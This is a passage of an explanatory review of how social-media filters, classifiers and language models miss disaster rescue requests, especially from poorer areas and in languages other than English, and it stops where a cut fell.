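Requests for rescue matter more here than general discussion. *Mining Social Media for Improved Fairness* (Wang, Mihunov and Lam) compared rescue requests on social media during Hurricane Harvey with 35 geographic, socioeconomic and digital measures. Areas were more likely to be well represented if more of their residents were young, educated, insured and online, and owned a home and a vehicle. This is a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence for the direction of the gap but not its size.

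### What the Harvey fairness test measured

Wang, Mihunov and Lam also worked on the random forest model of Harvey rescue requests, which passed all of its fairness checks. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Mihunov and colleagues gathered 1,808 rescue requests from tweets and volunteers' lists, which came from only 535 of the Houston area's 3,017 census block groups. The model predicted requests per 1,000 households from seven measures, including the shares of renters, roads in a flood zone and households with no computer.

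For each of nine measures of vulnerability and digital access, the team compared the best-off quarter of block groups with the rest, using three criteria:

- Independence: the predicted request rates are the same in both groups.
- Separation: among block groups with the same actual request rate, the predictions don't depend on group.
- Sufficiency: among block groups with the same predicted rate, the actual rates don't depend on group.

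The team expressed each result as a ratio, where 1 is perfect and anything above 1.25 counts as unfair. Of the 27 ratios, 26 were at most 1.021. The highest was 1.116, the sufficiency ratio for a housing and transportation index that includes crowded homes and households with no vehicle.

A model can get excellent results like these even if it predicts poorly. One that predicted the same rate everywhere would satisfy independence and separation perfectly. The Harvey model explained only 19% of the variation in request rates, so its ratios close to 1 are much less impressive than they would be for an accurate model. The team also ran the test on Boston house prices, where the model explained 88% of the variation, and found severe unfairness.

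The areas that sent no requests are a bigger problem. The team trained the model on 531 block groups that had sent requests and left out the 2,482 that had sent none. But Mihunov and colleagues note that three counties north of Houston flooded badly and sent few requests. The fairness criteria of separation and sufficiency both require an actual request rate, which the excluded areas didn't have.

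Even complete data on requests wouldn't show how many households need rescue. For example, two areas of equal size might each have 20 households that need rescue, but 10 request it in the first area and only 2 in the second. A model that predicts exactly 10 and 2 requests satisfies the fairness criteria of separation and sufficiency, because it makes no errors. If dispatchers send boats based on its predictions, 10 households in the first area and 18 in the second get no help.

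Independence would flag this example, but it would also flag a correct prediction that one area needs more help. The team assumed that vulnerable communities would have more people in need of rescue. If so, the model should have predicted higher rates for those communities, and equal rates are a warning sign. The test supports the claim that the model treats the requests in its data evenly, but not that an agency using the model would treat people in need evenly.

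The findings on devices also seem to conflict. In the random forest, areas where more households had no computer had higher predicted request rates, but Wang and colleagues found better representation in connected areas. Both could be true if poor access makes an area less likely to send any request, while the areas that do send some include many in serious trouble.

Evidence on disability is limited. The Harvey test included an index that combined disability with old age, childhood and single parenthood, so it could hide a gap affecting only disabled people.

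### Power cuts, fear and access to data

The worst-hit places may be the first to lose contact. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, more than 224,000 customers lost power in Jacksonville, Florida, and more than 45,000 in Ocala, according to Ma and colleagues. A phone needs a charged battery and a nearby mast that still has power. In the average Houston block group that sent requests during Hurricane Harvey, 53% of households had a cellular data plan. Many of the others would have lost internet access when their home connection failed.

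None of the four 311 studies accounts for power outages when modeling who reports. If poorer tracts lose power for longer, the models will attribute the missing reports to the residents rather than to the outages, and a city might run an advertising campaign when people needed a way to charge their phones.

Fear can stop people from reporting an emergency. Staff at one county agency found that some people who post about an emergency won't tell a government agency where they are. Someone with insecure immigration status may avoid officials even in a flood. Liu and colleagues list trust in government among the factors that affect reporting, but none of these studies estimates how many reports fear prevents. A low reporting rate could be due to fear, poor access or an expectation that nobody will come, and each needs a different remedy.

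Researchers can also miss people who do post. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended the free access to its data that many researchers and volunteer developers had relied on. That access had let people with no budget collect posts during a disaster and check who was missing from them. Large datasets had often cost money even before 2023, and Mihunov and colleagues bought close to 45 million Harvey tweets from the company.

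Ma and colleagues collected their posts through Brandwatch, a commercial service. Their search for the Southern California wildfires of January 2025 returned 131,268 posts. They removed duplicates and posts they couldn't match to a city with movement data, which left 28,267. The sample covered 29 communities and was far smaller than the Harvey collection, but the searches used different keywords, so the difference in size doesn't measure the effect of the new rules. The search terms they list are all in English, which would exclude many posts in other languages.

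The team's model, which estimates public mood, compensates for limited data by using examples from cities with similar populations and hazards. This can improve the estimates, but it can't recover a particular family's request for a boat.

### Does social media add voices that the telephone misses?

The main defense of social media is that emergency calls can fail too. During Harvey, callers couldn't get through to 911, and an online request may have been the only record some of them left. A person doesn't necessarily need an account, either. Many requests came from vulnerable areas with limited internet access, and Mihunov and colleagues think this is probably because people posted on behalf of elderly or disabled relatives. This helps people whose relatives are online and know they are in trouble, but not someone who lives alone and has lost touch with family.

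*CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) tests whether tweets add information to other sources. Four AI models estimated how much of each of 110 Houston ZIP codes flooded during Harvey, using tweets, 311 calls, rain gauges, aerial pictures and past aid records. Without the tweets, the average error rose by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In one case, it rose from 11.1 to 17.7. Tweets therefore contained information about the flood that the other sources lacked. They mattered much less for estimates of building damage, which relied more on 311 calls and past losses.

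The same study found that where a ZIP code had no local posts or 311 reports, the models estimated almost no flooding, even if the area had flooded. Underestimates clustered at the edge of the flood zone, where there were few posts. In one ZIP code with 20 tweets and 20 calls, a model estimated that 35% of the area had flooded when the true figure was 72%. The tweets were about closed highways, and the model had little information about the residential streets behind them.

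The defense holds for areas, since posts help show where the water is. It is plausible but unproven for individuals. To test it, researchers would need to match online rescue requests with 911 logs and count the people who had reached nobody by phone. None of these Harvey studies did this.

Adding a second reporting channel also helps less if the same people are missing from both. Signals that don't depend on reports, such as flood sensors and stormwater maps, could cover more of them. In the New York storm, 433,079 people lived in high-risk tracts with no 311 flood report, but only 113,738 lived in high-risk tracts that also had no flood sensor and no flooding predicted on the city's stormwater maps. An agency could use these signals to choose which streets without reports to check, though someone would still have to go door to door.

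## Why do text filters miss urgent requests from unfamiliar places and disasters?

A text filter for disaster posts is usually a classifier, which is software that assigns each message to a category such as "infrastructure damage" or "requests or urgent needs". To build one, researchers collect posts that contain chosen keywords, pay people to label a sample, train a model to reproduce the labels, and test it on labeled posts it didn't see in training. Urgent messages can be missed at every stage, but the test counts only the ones the trained model misclassifies.

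### From 25 million tweets to 77,000

Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021), in *HumAID*, describe how they built a widely used set of labeled tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Their counts show how much each step removed, both overall and for the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador:

| Tweets left after each step | All 19 disasters | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Collected by keyword | 24,859,155 | 1,756,267 |
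| Posted during the disaster | 16.4 million | 884,783 |
| From the affected area | 7.1 million | 172,067 |
| In English | 6.9 million | 19,988 |
| Relevant, according to an older classifier | 2.4 million | 11,269 |
| At least three words, near-duplicates removed | 337,000 | 2,007 |
| Sampled for labeling | 109,612 | 2,000 |
| Labeled, with enough agreement | 77,196 | 1,594 |

The keywords were names and hashtags tied to each event. If the woman in the flooded house had posted in English that the water was on the fourth stair and her father needed oxygen, but hadn't named the storm, her post would not be among the 24.9 million. Nobody knows how many posts like hers there were.

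Gopal, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards*, reviewed 250 studies and found that about 70% used keywords to collect posts. Some researchers also exclude posts containing certain words, to filter out phrases such as "landslide victory". The review team tested about 56 such words on 1,000 tweets from India. This removed roughly 80% of the irrelevant tweets but also about 20% of the relevant data, with much of that loss due to music-related words. The team still considers the method effective as a first filter, but losing a fifth of rescue requests before any classifier has processed them would be a serious failure. Only about 2% of the studies checked what their exclusion rules had removed.

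Alam and colleagues kept only tweets from the affected areas, because eyewitnesses are the most useful source. About 98% of tweets had no GPS coordinates, so they used the place attached to the tweet or the location in the user's profile instead. Many of the Harvey rescue requests probably came from relatives, but this filter would remove a post by a daughter in Chicago about her father in Houston. They also kept only tweets in English, which removed 88% of the remaining tweets from Ecuador.

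The older classifier then removed about 4.5 million of the remaining 6.9 million tweets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 77%. If it removed a plea by mistake, no one labeled that plea, so the new model couldn't learn from it and testing couldn't reveal the error.

Removing near-duplicates is sensible when building a dataset, because thousands of people may repost the same headline. The team treated two tweets as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their words and word pairs exceeded 0.75. The plea "family trapped on roof please send boat to 12 Oak Street" has 11 words and 10 pairs of neighboring words. If another family posts the same sentence from number 48, the two posts share 18 of those 21 features, and their similarity is 0.86. Dropping one of them does little harm to a dataset, but an agency that used the same rule during a flood could miss a household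 that needs rescue.

Finally, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled the sample. A tweet needed the same label from two out of three workers, and about 30% of the sample didn't meet that requirement. Those tweets were presumably harder to classify, so a test on the rest is easier than real use.

### Requests are rare, and average scores hide them

Of the 77,196 labeled tweets, 2,619 (3.4%) are requests or urgent needs. About 28% describe rescue, volunteering or donation efforts, and 12% offer sympathy or prayers. The team deliberately sampled from every category, so these shares show what a model has to learn from, not what people post in a disaster. Hurricane Maria, Hurricane Harvey and the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, account for 62% of the requests, while the 2018 Maryland floods account for only one request.

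The category also doesn't quite match what a rescuer would want. Its definition covers needs such as food, water, clothing, money and blood, so an appeal for donations could count as a request. Each tweet could have only one label, and workers might well have put a family's plea for a boat under rescue efforts instead.

Alam and colleagues trained models on 70% of the tweets, used 10% to tune them and tested them on the remaining 20%. The best model scored a weighted F1 of 0.76 on all the disasters combined. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so 0.76 could mean 90% precision and 66% recall, or the reverse. "Weighted" means that each category counts in proportion to its size, so a model that scored 0.80 on every other category and zero on requests would still have a weighted F1 of 0.77. The team published no separate score for requests. In the tests on single disasters, it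 also dropped any category with fewer than 15 tweets, so the Maryland result doesn't measure performance on requests.

TREC Incident Streams, an evaluation challenge for disaster software, came closer to responders' needs by having tweets labeled for how critical they were as well as for their subject. The 2018 data had 19,784 tweets, and the collection later grew to more than 70 events and 25 types of information. Requests are even rarer in this collection. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) prepared a version with 33 events for *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, and only 74 of its 9,365 test tweets were requests or urgent needs. If a filter caught half of those 74, the margin of error on its recall would be about 11 percentage points either way.

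### When the next disaster is somewhere else

Another weakness of the HumAID tests is that the training and test tweets come from the same disasters, so a model can do well by learning facts about those disasters that are useless in the next one. In the labeled data, requests make up 9.7% of the tweets about Hurricane Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico, and 1.1% of those about the 2016 earthquake in Kaikoura, New Zealand. A model could reduce its training errors by treating "Puerto Rico" as evidence that a tweet is a request and "Kaikoura" as evidence that it isn't. After another earthquake in Kaikoura, this shortcut would rank real requests lower. A request naming a town absent from the training data would also get no boost from the town's name, even if it was otherwise worded exactly like one from Puerto Rico.

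Seeberger and colleagues tested models on later disasters than those in the training data, which is much closer to real use. They also tried to remove the shortcuts, in four steps:

1. Software marks the words most closely tied to one event, which are names, hashtags and numbers.
2. A small "bias model" learns to guess the category from those words alone.
3. The main model trains alongside it, and their combined prediction gives the bias model a weight of 10%. The bias model accounts for part of what the names can predict, so the main model has less reason to learn it. The team also hides half of the marked words at random.
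4. When a new disaster comes, the team discards the bias model and uses only the main one.

The main model also has a separate component for each type of disaster, so that hurricanes, which dominate the data, don't determine how it processes posts about fires.

The table gives macro-averaged recall, the average of the recall in each category, with every category counting equally. All four methods build on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. Masking only hides the marked words during training, and Corsair is an earlier method for removing bias.

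| Average recall on later disasters | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.7% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| Masking | 69.3% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| Corsair | 68.9% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| New method | 71.9% | 56.4% | 54.0% |

The new method outperformed plain BERT and had the best F1 on all three datasets. But on the TREC data, Corsair's recall was 6 points higher than the new method's, and its precision was nearly 7 points lower. Ranking methods by F1 doesn't account for how many false alarms an agency can handle, and one with enough people to read the extra ones should probably prefer Corsair there.

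Hiding names and hashtags raised average recall by 3.6 points on CrisisLex and 5.4 on TREC. This is good evidence that filters use them as shortcuts, and that part of the problem is easy to fix.

None of these figures is the recall for requests. CrisisLex, a collection of tweets from 26 crises, has no category for them. The HumAID test has nine categories, so BERT could have averaged 68.7% by finding no requests and averaging 77% on the other eight categories, or by finding every request and averaging 65% on the rest. Macro averages are still better than weighted ones, because a complete failure on requests would lower a model's maximum possible score by a ninth instead of a thirtieth.

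### Training in the first hours

An agency has little time to label posts from a new disaster while it is happening, so a common compromise is to label a few by hand and let the model label the rest. The model then also trains on its high-confidence labels, called pseudo-labels, as if people had supplied them.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *DeCrisisMB* that training a model on its own confident labels can make it neglect whole categories. The model labels more examples from the categories it finds easy, so further training makes it more confident about those and worse at the rest. This happened even though the team had drawn equal numbers of tweets from eight HumAID categories, so rarity isn't the only reason a model neglects a category. In a real stream of posts, however, rarity would probably make the problem worse.

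One remedy is to store the pseudo-labels for each category separately and draw the same number from each category in every round of training. With only three hand-labeled hurricane tweets per category, this raised accuracy from 39% to 58%. With 50 per category, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 78.9%. In a separate experiment with ten labels per category, equal sampling improved accuracy almost as much as deleting every wrong pseudo-label, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct labels.

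The test categories were equal in size, so accuracy here equals average recall across categories. Zou and colleagues charted each category's accuracy during training and listed requests among the "life-essential" categories at risk of neglect, but their tables report only averages.

They also tested models on other types of disaster. With ten labels per category, a model trained on floods, wildfires and earthquakes reached 68.3% on hurricane tweets, compared with 73.4% for one trained on hurricanes. A model trained on hurricanes lost only one point when tested on the other disasters. These results are reassuring about new types of disaster but less so about unfamiliar places, because all the tweets came from HumAID, so they were in English, had passed the same filters and used the same category definitions. A new disaster in a region that the dataset barely covers would be a harder test.

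### Do language models solve it?

A large language model can sort posts from written instructions, without thousands of labeled examples, so it should depend less on which disasters researchers have labeled. Seeberger and colleagues gave four open models the labeling guidelines and one example per category. The best of them had a macro F1 of 58% on HumAID, compared with 71% for the team's own method. It also took 409 times as long per post as that method.

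These results are weak evidence of what is possible in late 2026. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and were already far from the best when the study came out, and newer ones would very likely do better. The comparison also penalizes models for drawing category boundaries differently from the dataset. For example, a model that files a plea for a boat under "rescue efforts" is marked wrong even though it detected the plea.

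*Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (Zguir, Ofli and Imran, 2025) describes software that classifies posts by more useful criteria. It identifies whether a post is a request, an offer, both or neither, and which supplies, actions or personnel it mentions. It also checks whether the post is actionable, meaning that it has enough detail, such as time, place and urgency, for someone to act on it. For each new post, the software includes the most similar labeled examples and some random ones in its instructions to a language model.

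The team tested five models, including GPT-4o mini, on tweets that GPT-4o had written and on 200 real tweets from Hurricane Sandy. Another 100 or so real tweets served as examples. The best F1 scores with this method were:

| Task | Artificial tweets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Request, offer or other | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Supplies | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Actions, such as search and rescue | 0.77 | 0.61 |
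| Personnel, such as paramedics | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Actionable or not | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The software is much better at recognizing a need for blankets than a need for rescue. Zguir and colleagues suggest that people usually name the supplies they need but only imply that they need someone to come. Someone who writes "The water is at the fourth stair" is asking for a boat without saying so. The list of categories also favors supplies, with 946 entries for supplies, 90 for actions and 57 for personnel, because the team drew it from humanitarian organizations' documents, which are mostly about supplies.

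All the real tweets were in English and from one storm in 2012. They came from a collection of requests and offers, so the test didn't measure how well the models find a few pleas among millions of other posts. The scores combine requests with offers, and the team reported no recall for requests. The gap between the two columns shows that a vendor who tests only on artificial messages could badly overestimate performance.

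### Finding the place

After a filter flags a plea for help, someone still has to find the house. Few tweets have coordinates, so software usually has to work out the location from the text. It first identifies which words are a place name, then looks the name up in a database of places, and then chooses between the matches, since many towns have an Oak Street.

Each step can fail for some people more than others. *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media with Machine Learning* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) cites research that found name-recognition software less accurate for women's names than for men's. It also mentions that other researchers suspect the software has further social biases. This is a position paper with no new data, and errors on personal names don't prove errors on place names.

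The lookup can return only places in its database. If the lanes of an informal settlement have no official names, or residents give directions from a shop or a water tank, the software may find nothing, or find a street with the same name on the other side of the city. None of the studies here measured how often this happens in poorer areas.

A location can also be correct but too vague. One Kerala tweet that the HumAID workers labeled as a request asked India's prime minister for more army help because the "Chenganoor area is in very dangerous condition". Software could easily place that area on a map of India, but a boat crew would need to know the street.

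Which requests get missed depends on an agency's policy for what counts as an actionable post, as well as on its software. If an agency ranks posts by whether they are actionable, posts from people too frightened or hurried to give an address go to the bottom of the list. A better rule would send urgent posts without a location to a person who can reply and ask for one, as staff at one county agency already do.

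### What a score says about people reached

A classifier's recall on a benchmark measures only one of the steps that determine how many requests responders can act on. In a made-up example, keywords catch 60% of the requests that people post, the classifier flags 70% of those, and software finds a usable location for half of the flagged ones. Responders could act on 21% of the requests, but a paper about the classifier would report a recall of 70%.

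Tests with responders during real disasters would give a better answer, but the review by Gopal and colleagues doesn't report how many studies ran them. It records 27 details about each study, including the platform, the algorithm and the score, but not whether responders used the system in a live event. About 65% of the studies evaluated performance, and those with classifiers often relied on accuracy, precision, recall or F1. About 39% used no case study. Only 7% of the disaster management studies tried to identify what people needed, the least common of the nine uses the review tracked.

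A filter can be worth having even if it overlooks half of the requests. Most agencies don't monitor social media during an incident, so an agency that starts reading flagged posts will find some people it would otherwise have missed. The case for a filter is much weaker where volunteers or staff already read the posts. If they stop reading posts the filter ranks low, they may miss requests they would have found before, especially from places and disasters that the training data left out.

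## How often are messages in other languages and dialects misjudged?

Most research on text filters uses English. *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 355 recent papers. Of the 89 text collections covered, 47 were in English only. Yet of the 18 or so worst disasters since 1995, only three struck countries where English has any official status (India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka).

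The miss rate for messages in other languages depends on the language, how people write it and which model is used. In the best test on real messages, leading models missed about a third of emergencies, both in English and in six South Asian languages. In a much smaller test in Hausa, a major West African language, small models did very badly, while one top model did almost as well as in English.

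### How language leads to misses

A model learns a language from examples, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few. The main commercial translation services together cover fewer than 200, according to Lewis and colleagues. A related problem is that software splits each message into pieces called tokens before a language model processes it, and the splitting rules are derived mainly from English text. "Water" is usually one token, but the word for water in another script may become several. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that other languages can need up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content, which makes their messages slower and more expensive to process.

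Spelling also varies more in some languages. Haiti's government did not formalize a writing system for Haitian Creole until the 20th century, and social pressure still leads many Haitians to write in French, according to *Data-adaptive Transfer Learning for Translation* (2022). A sample sentence in *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021) begins "Infomation sou kestion", where the standard spelling is "Enfòmasyon sou kesyon". A Haitian reader would barely notice the difference, but a keyword filter that matches only the standard spellings would miss both words.

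People who speak languages with non-Roman scripts often type them in Roman letters, as in "aap kaise hain", Hindi for "how are you?" Many also mix two languages in one message, which is called code-mixing. One user of an Indian health service asked "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", meaning what to do and not do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labeled this too vague to classify, although it could classify similar questions in English and in Marathi script. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) gave publicly downloadable models instructions in romanized Indian languages mixed with English, and the models performed steadily worse as the mixing increased.

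Dialect can mislead a model that seems to know the language. About 120 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, in which "my pikin body dey hot" means "my child has a fever". Software that treats this as badly written English may miss both the child and the fever. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) cites translation tests in which models scored between 76 and 83 on the variety the BBC publishes, but about 54 on the Pidgin people use in their communities. A vendor that tested only the BBC variety could therefore report in good faith that its product handles Pidgin.

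Idioms for danger can also cause misses. The Spanish phrase "estamos con el agua al cuello" literally means "we're up to our necks in water", but people also say it when they are short of money. "We're in deep trouble" is usually a good translation, but if the woman in the flooded house wrote the phrase, that translation would leave out how high the water was. It is unknown how often idioms cause misses.

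### Learning from another language's disasters

Before large language models, researchers tried to make up for the lack of data with cross-lingual transfer, training a classifier on labeled messages in one language and using it on another. Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016), in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, sorted tweets about earthquakes and floods by type of information. For tweets about an earthquake in Guatemala, adding mostly Italian tweets to the Costa Rican training data raised average recall from 55% to 66%. Italian and Spanish have many similar words, and the same Italian tweets were less useful for classifying English ones.

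Local examples mattered much more. For the 2015 Nepal earthquake, a classifier trained on four earlier earthquakes had an average recall of 25%. Adding almost 2,000 labeled tweets from Nepal raised it to 86%, but no agency has that many labeled local tweets in the first hours.

Later results were better. Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios*, combined seven datasets and tested classifiers on disasters that were not in the training data. For Spanish-language tweets about earthquakes, the best F1 score with only English training data was 86%, achieved by first translating everything into English. A multilingual model that processed the Spanish text directly reached 85%, and a classifier trained on Spanish earthquake tweets reached 83%.

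This was good evidence that transfer can work between major European languages, but Spanish and Italian are not low-resource languages (those with little text or speech available for training AI). The task was also easier than triage, because the classifier only had to decide whether a tweet was related to a crisis. It did not have to distinguish a request for a boat from a prayer for the victims.

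### Same emergency, different urgency

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the study closest to this question. One part tests translation and the other judgments of urgency. It appeared as a preprint in February and in revised form at a conference in June.

For the translation part, they gave four downloadable models about 2,000 sentences on COVID-19 in each of 30 languages. They scored the results with spBLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores below 20 as a serious loss of information, above 35 as understandable and above 40 as good enough for a general picture of events. The table gives the best score that any of the four models achieved:

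| Language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 53 | 47 |
| Bengali | 51 | 35 |
| Hindi | 44 | 30 |
| Ganda (Uganda) | 39 | 22 |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 37 | 25 |
| Tigrinya (Eritrea and Ethiopia) | 33 | 17 |
| Hausa | 31 | 20 |

Three of the four models scored higher on average when translating into English than out of it. The strongest, Meta's NLLB, averaged 41 into English and 32 out of it. These scores suggest that understanding affected communities is easier than giving them information. The February version concluded the opposite, which the June version corrects. Scores in different output languages aren't strictly comparable, but the correction matters for triage because incoming reports need translation into English, the direction that seems to work better.

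Some individual scores may be wrong. NLLB scored 5.6 translating from English into Latin American Spanish, where another model scored 46.8. A gap that large for such a common language looks more like a setup error than a lack of ability. In four other rows, NLLB has exactly the same value on two different measures, which is probably a copying mistake.

For the urgency part, a chatbot wrote disaster scenarios in English, and the researchers selected 100. A small version of NLLB translated them into more than 30 languages in the February version, or 29 in the June one. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, then chose one of six labels from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". These are the four scenarios with the most varied labels across six languages:

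| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado in city center, rescuers needed | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising fast, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
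| Strong winds, minor damage possible | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No label |

If an agency ranked reports by these labels, the Amharic speakers would come last in every case. But the model also did poorly in English, where it rated possible minor wind damage above fast-rising rivers.

Some of these errors come from translation. The original wind message asks for help with loose objects and trees, but the Marathi and Amharic versions leave out the request. The Chinese version of the gas leak message reads most naturally as a leak of "atmosphere". Other errors come from the model, which rated the Spanish tornado message "Low" even though the translation is mostly accurate.

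The human judgments help to show whether the translation or the model caused the inconsistency. Eight people, two each for Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, labeled half of the scenarios in English and half in their own language. They read the same machine translations as the model, and the overall spread of their labels was similar in every language. This suggests that the translations usually preserved enough for people to recognize the urgency, so the model itself probably caused most of its inconsistency in those four languages.

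However, each scenario got only one label per language, so the study can't show how often two Hindi speakers would disagree. Similar overall spreads of ratings can also hide differences on particular scenarios. Two-thirds of the scenarios rated "Very Low" in English became "Low" in translation, and a few fell from "Critical" to "Not Urgent". The eight people were also graduate students, not dispatchers.

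The model reached a classification rate of 80% in only 14 languages, out of 32 in the February version and 30 in the June one. This rate is the share of answers that contained a usable label, whether or not the label was correct. In the other languages, the model refused, rambled or used a label that wasn't on the list in more than a fifth of its answers. An agency would at least notice a missing label and could send the report to a person.

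In the 14 languages where the model usually gave a label, it tended to overrate urgency. Of the scenarios it rated "Medium" in English, 51.5% became "High" in translation. This causes more false alarms than misses, but if half of the reports on a list are rated "High", the ratings don't help much in deciding whom to help first.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude in both versions of their paper that current language models are not suitable for automatic triage of real crises. Their evidence supports this for Llama 3.2, a small model that officially supports only eight languages, but not for the best models. The test messages were written by a chatbot in English and then machine-translated. Translation made the test harder than real use, since a Marathi speaker would write her own Marathi, but the chatbot's tidy sentences made it easier, since real pleas are messier.

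### Is the gap closing?

The best models probably lose less accuracy than small ones when they work in languages other than English. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 medical questions in English and Hausa, including what to do about a sick child who couldn't drink. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful). Five small models that run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a leading model accessed through Google's Gemini service, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers.

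Some of the small models' failures were obvious, such as when one returned nothing, as it often did, or another answered in Swahili, as it did for many of the Hausa questions. A fluent wrong answer is more dangerous because the person asking can't tell it's wrong. The two scorers agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm, and the share of harmful Hausa answers from small models was 38% or 25% depending on how the team settled the disagreements. The exact figures mean little because there were only 12 questions and one leading model, but the difference between small and leading models is too large to be due to chance.

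A test in Polish fits the same pattern. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-5 chose the right level of urgency in 93% of cases in English and 87% in Polish. Two older models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, each scored about 17 points lower in Polish than in English. None of these differences was statistically significant, and judging by the percentages, the test used only about 30 cases per language.

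A model can also rate a message as about equally severe in different languages and still recommend different responses. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages. The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 every time, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish, and never in Hindi or Japanese.

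Wong's explanation is that the model infers the patient's country from the language and applies that country's customs. When the English message placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 7%. When the Hindi message placed the patient in the United States, it rose from zero to 73%. But the inferred country can't fully explain the differences, because with a US location the rate was 97% in Chinese and only 40% in English. The test covered one model and one ambiguous case, and no doctor judged what the right answer was. Still, an emergency center knows which area it serves, so it should state that in the model's instructions and then check whether the rates match across languages.

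### Roman letters: more confusion, but not many more misses

The evidence from real messages comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which used 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal health organization in India. People labeled each message as an emergency, not an emergency or lacking enough information. Senders wrote 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in Roman letters.

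The headline result is that overall scores fell by up to 24 points for romanized messages, depending on the language and model. For emergencies, the picture is quite different. These are averages for the four best models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| How the models labeled true emergencies | English | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68% | 67% | 65% |
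| Not enough information | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Not an emergency | 16% | 21% | 15% |

Recall differed by only 1.4 points between native and romanized script. The bigger problem is that the models missed about a third of emergencies in either script. If an agency has a person follow up every message that lacks information, romanized emergencies are less likely to be missed than those in native script, because the models wrongly dismiss fewer of them. If nobody follows up, romanized emergencies are slightly more likely to be missed.

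Romanization mainly created extra work. The share of non-emergencies that the models labeled "not enough information" rose from 13% to 25%, and false alarms rose from 4% to 7%. Khullar and colleagues estimate that the performance gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the organization's 41 million users, though most of these wouldn't be missed emergencies. The estimate assumes one message per user and treats a fall in the overall score as a rise in the error rate.

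To check that the script itself was responsible, the team had GPT-4o write the same 453 health questions in both scripts. Scores averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. In the real messages, about three-quarters or more of the errors in romanized Telugu and Kannada arose because a model hadn't understood the message. When a model made an error in romanized Hindi, it had usually understood the message but chosen the wrong label.

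Further training can probably fix much of this. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing messages to the right category, a multilingual model was correct for 79.5% of romanized and code-mixed messages, and did worst on Arabic in Roman letters, at 73%. Further training on suitable examples raised the overall figure to 96%. An English-based model also reached 96% after further training, but was correct for only 74% of messages in native scripts. An agency therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for each way its residents write.

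No study here tested a leading 2026 model on real emergency messages and reported recall by language. The gap between languages appears small for the best models when the languages are widely written, and large for the small models that an agency might run itself to save money or keep working when the internet fails. There is too little evidence to estimate the gap for dialects.

### What volunteers did in Haiti

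After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people there could text requests for help to 4636. At the peak, more than 5,000 messages arrived per hour, over 80% of them in Haitian Creole, which most aid workers couldn't read. A group called Mission 4636 recruited Creole speakers around the world to translate the messages and work out where they came from. According to *TICO-19* (2020), the volunteers' translations then went to aid agencies for triage and action.

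If each message took two minutes, keeping up with 4,000 Creole messages an hour would have required about 133 people working at once. Few cities could staff that, but Haiti had a large diaspora who wanted to help. The volunteers could also recognize a local landmark from a misspelled name, which translation software can't do.

Microsoft built a Creole translator in 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes, starting with no knowledge of the language. The team used the Bible, other available texts and help from a few native speakers, and eventually had about 150,000 segments of text. *Leveraging LLMs for MT in Crisis Scenarios* (2024) reports that the translator scored almost 30 into English and 18.3 out of English on BLEU, a measure similar to spBLEU. The translations were good enough for relief workers to use, but the software came too late for most people trapped under rubble.

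Lewis and colleagues cite Munro (2013), who worked on the project's data and claimed that the effort saved thousands of lives. They give no figures for how many messages the volunteers mistranslated or how long people waited. The Haiti project therefore shows that human translation can work on a large scale, but not that it misses fewer emergencies than today's software.

### Translate, read the original or ask a speaker?

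An agency has three main options, and the evidence allows only a rough comparison:

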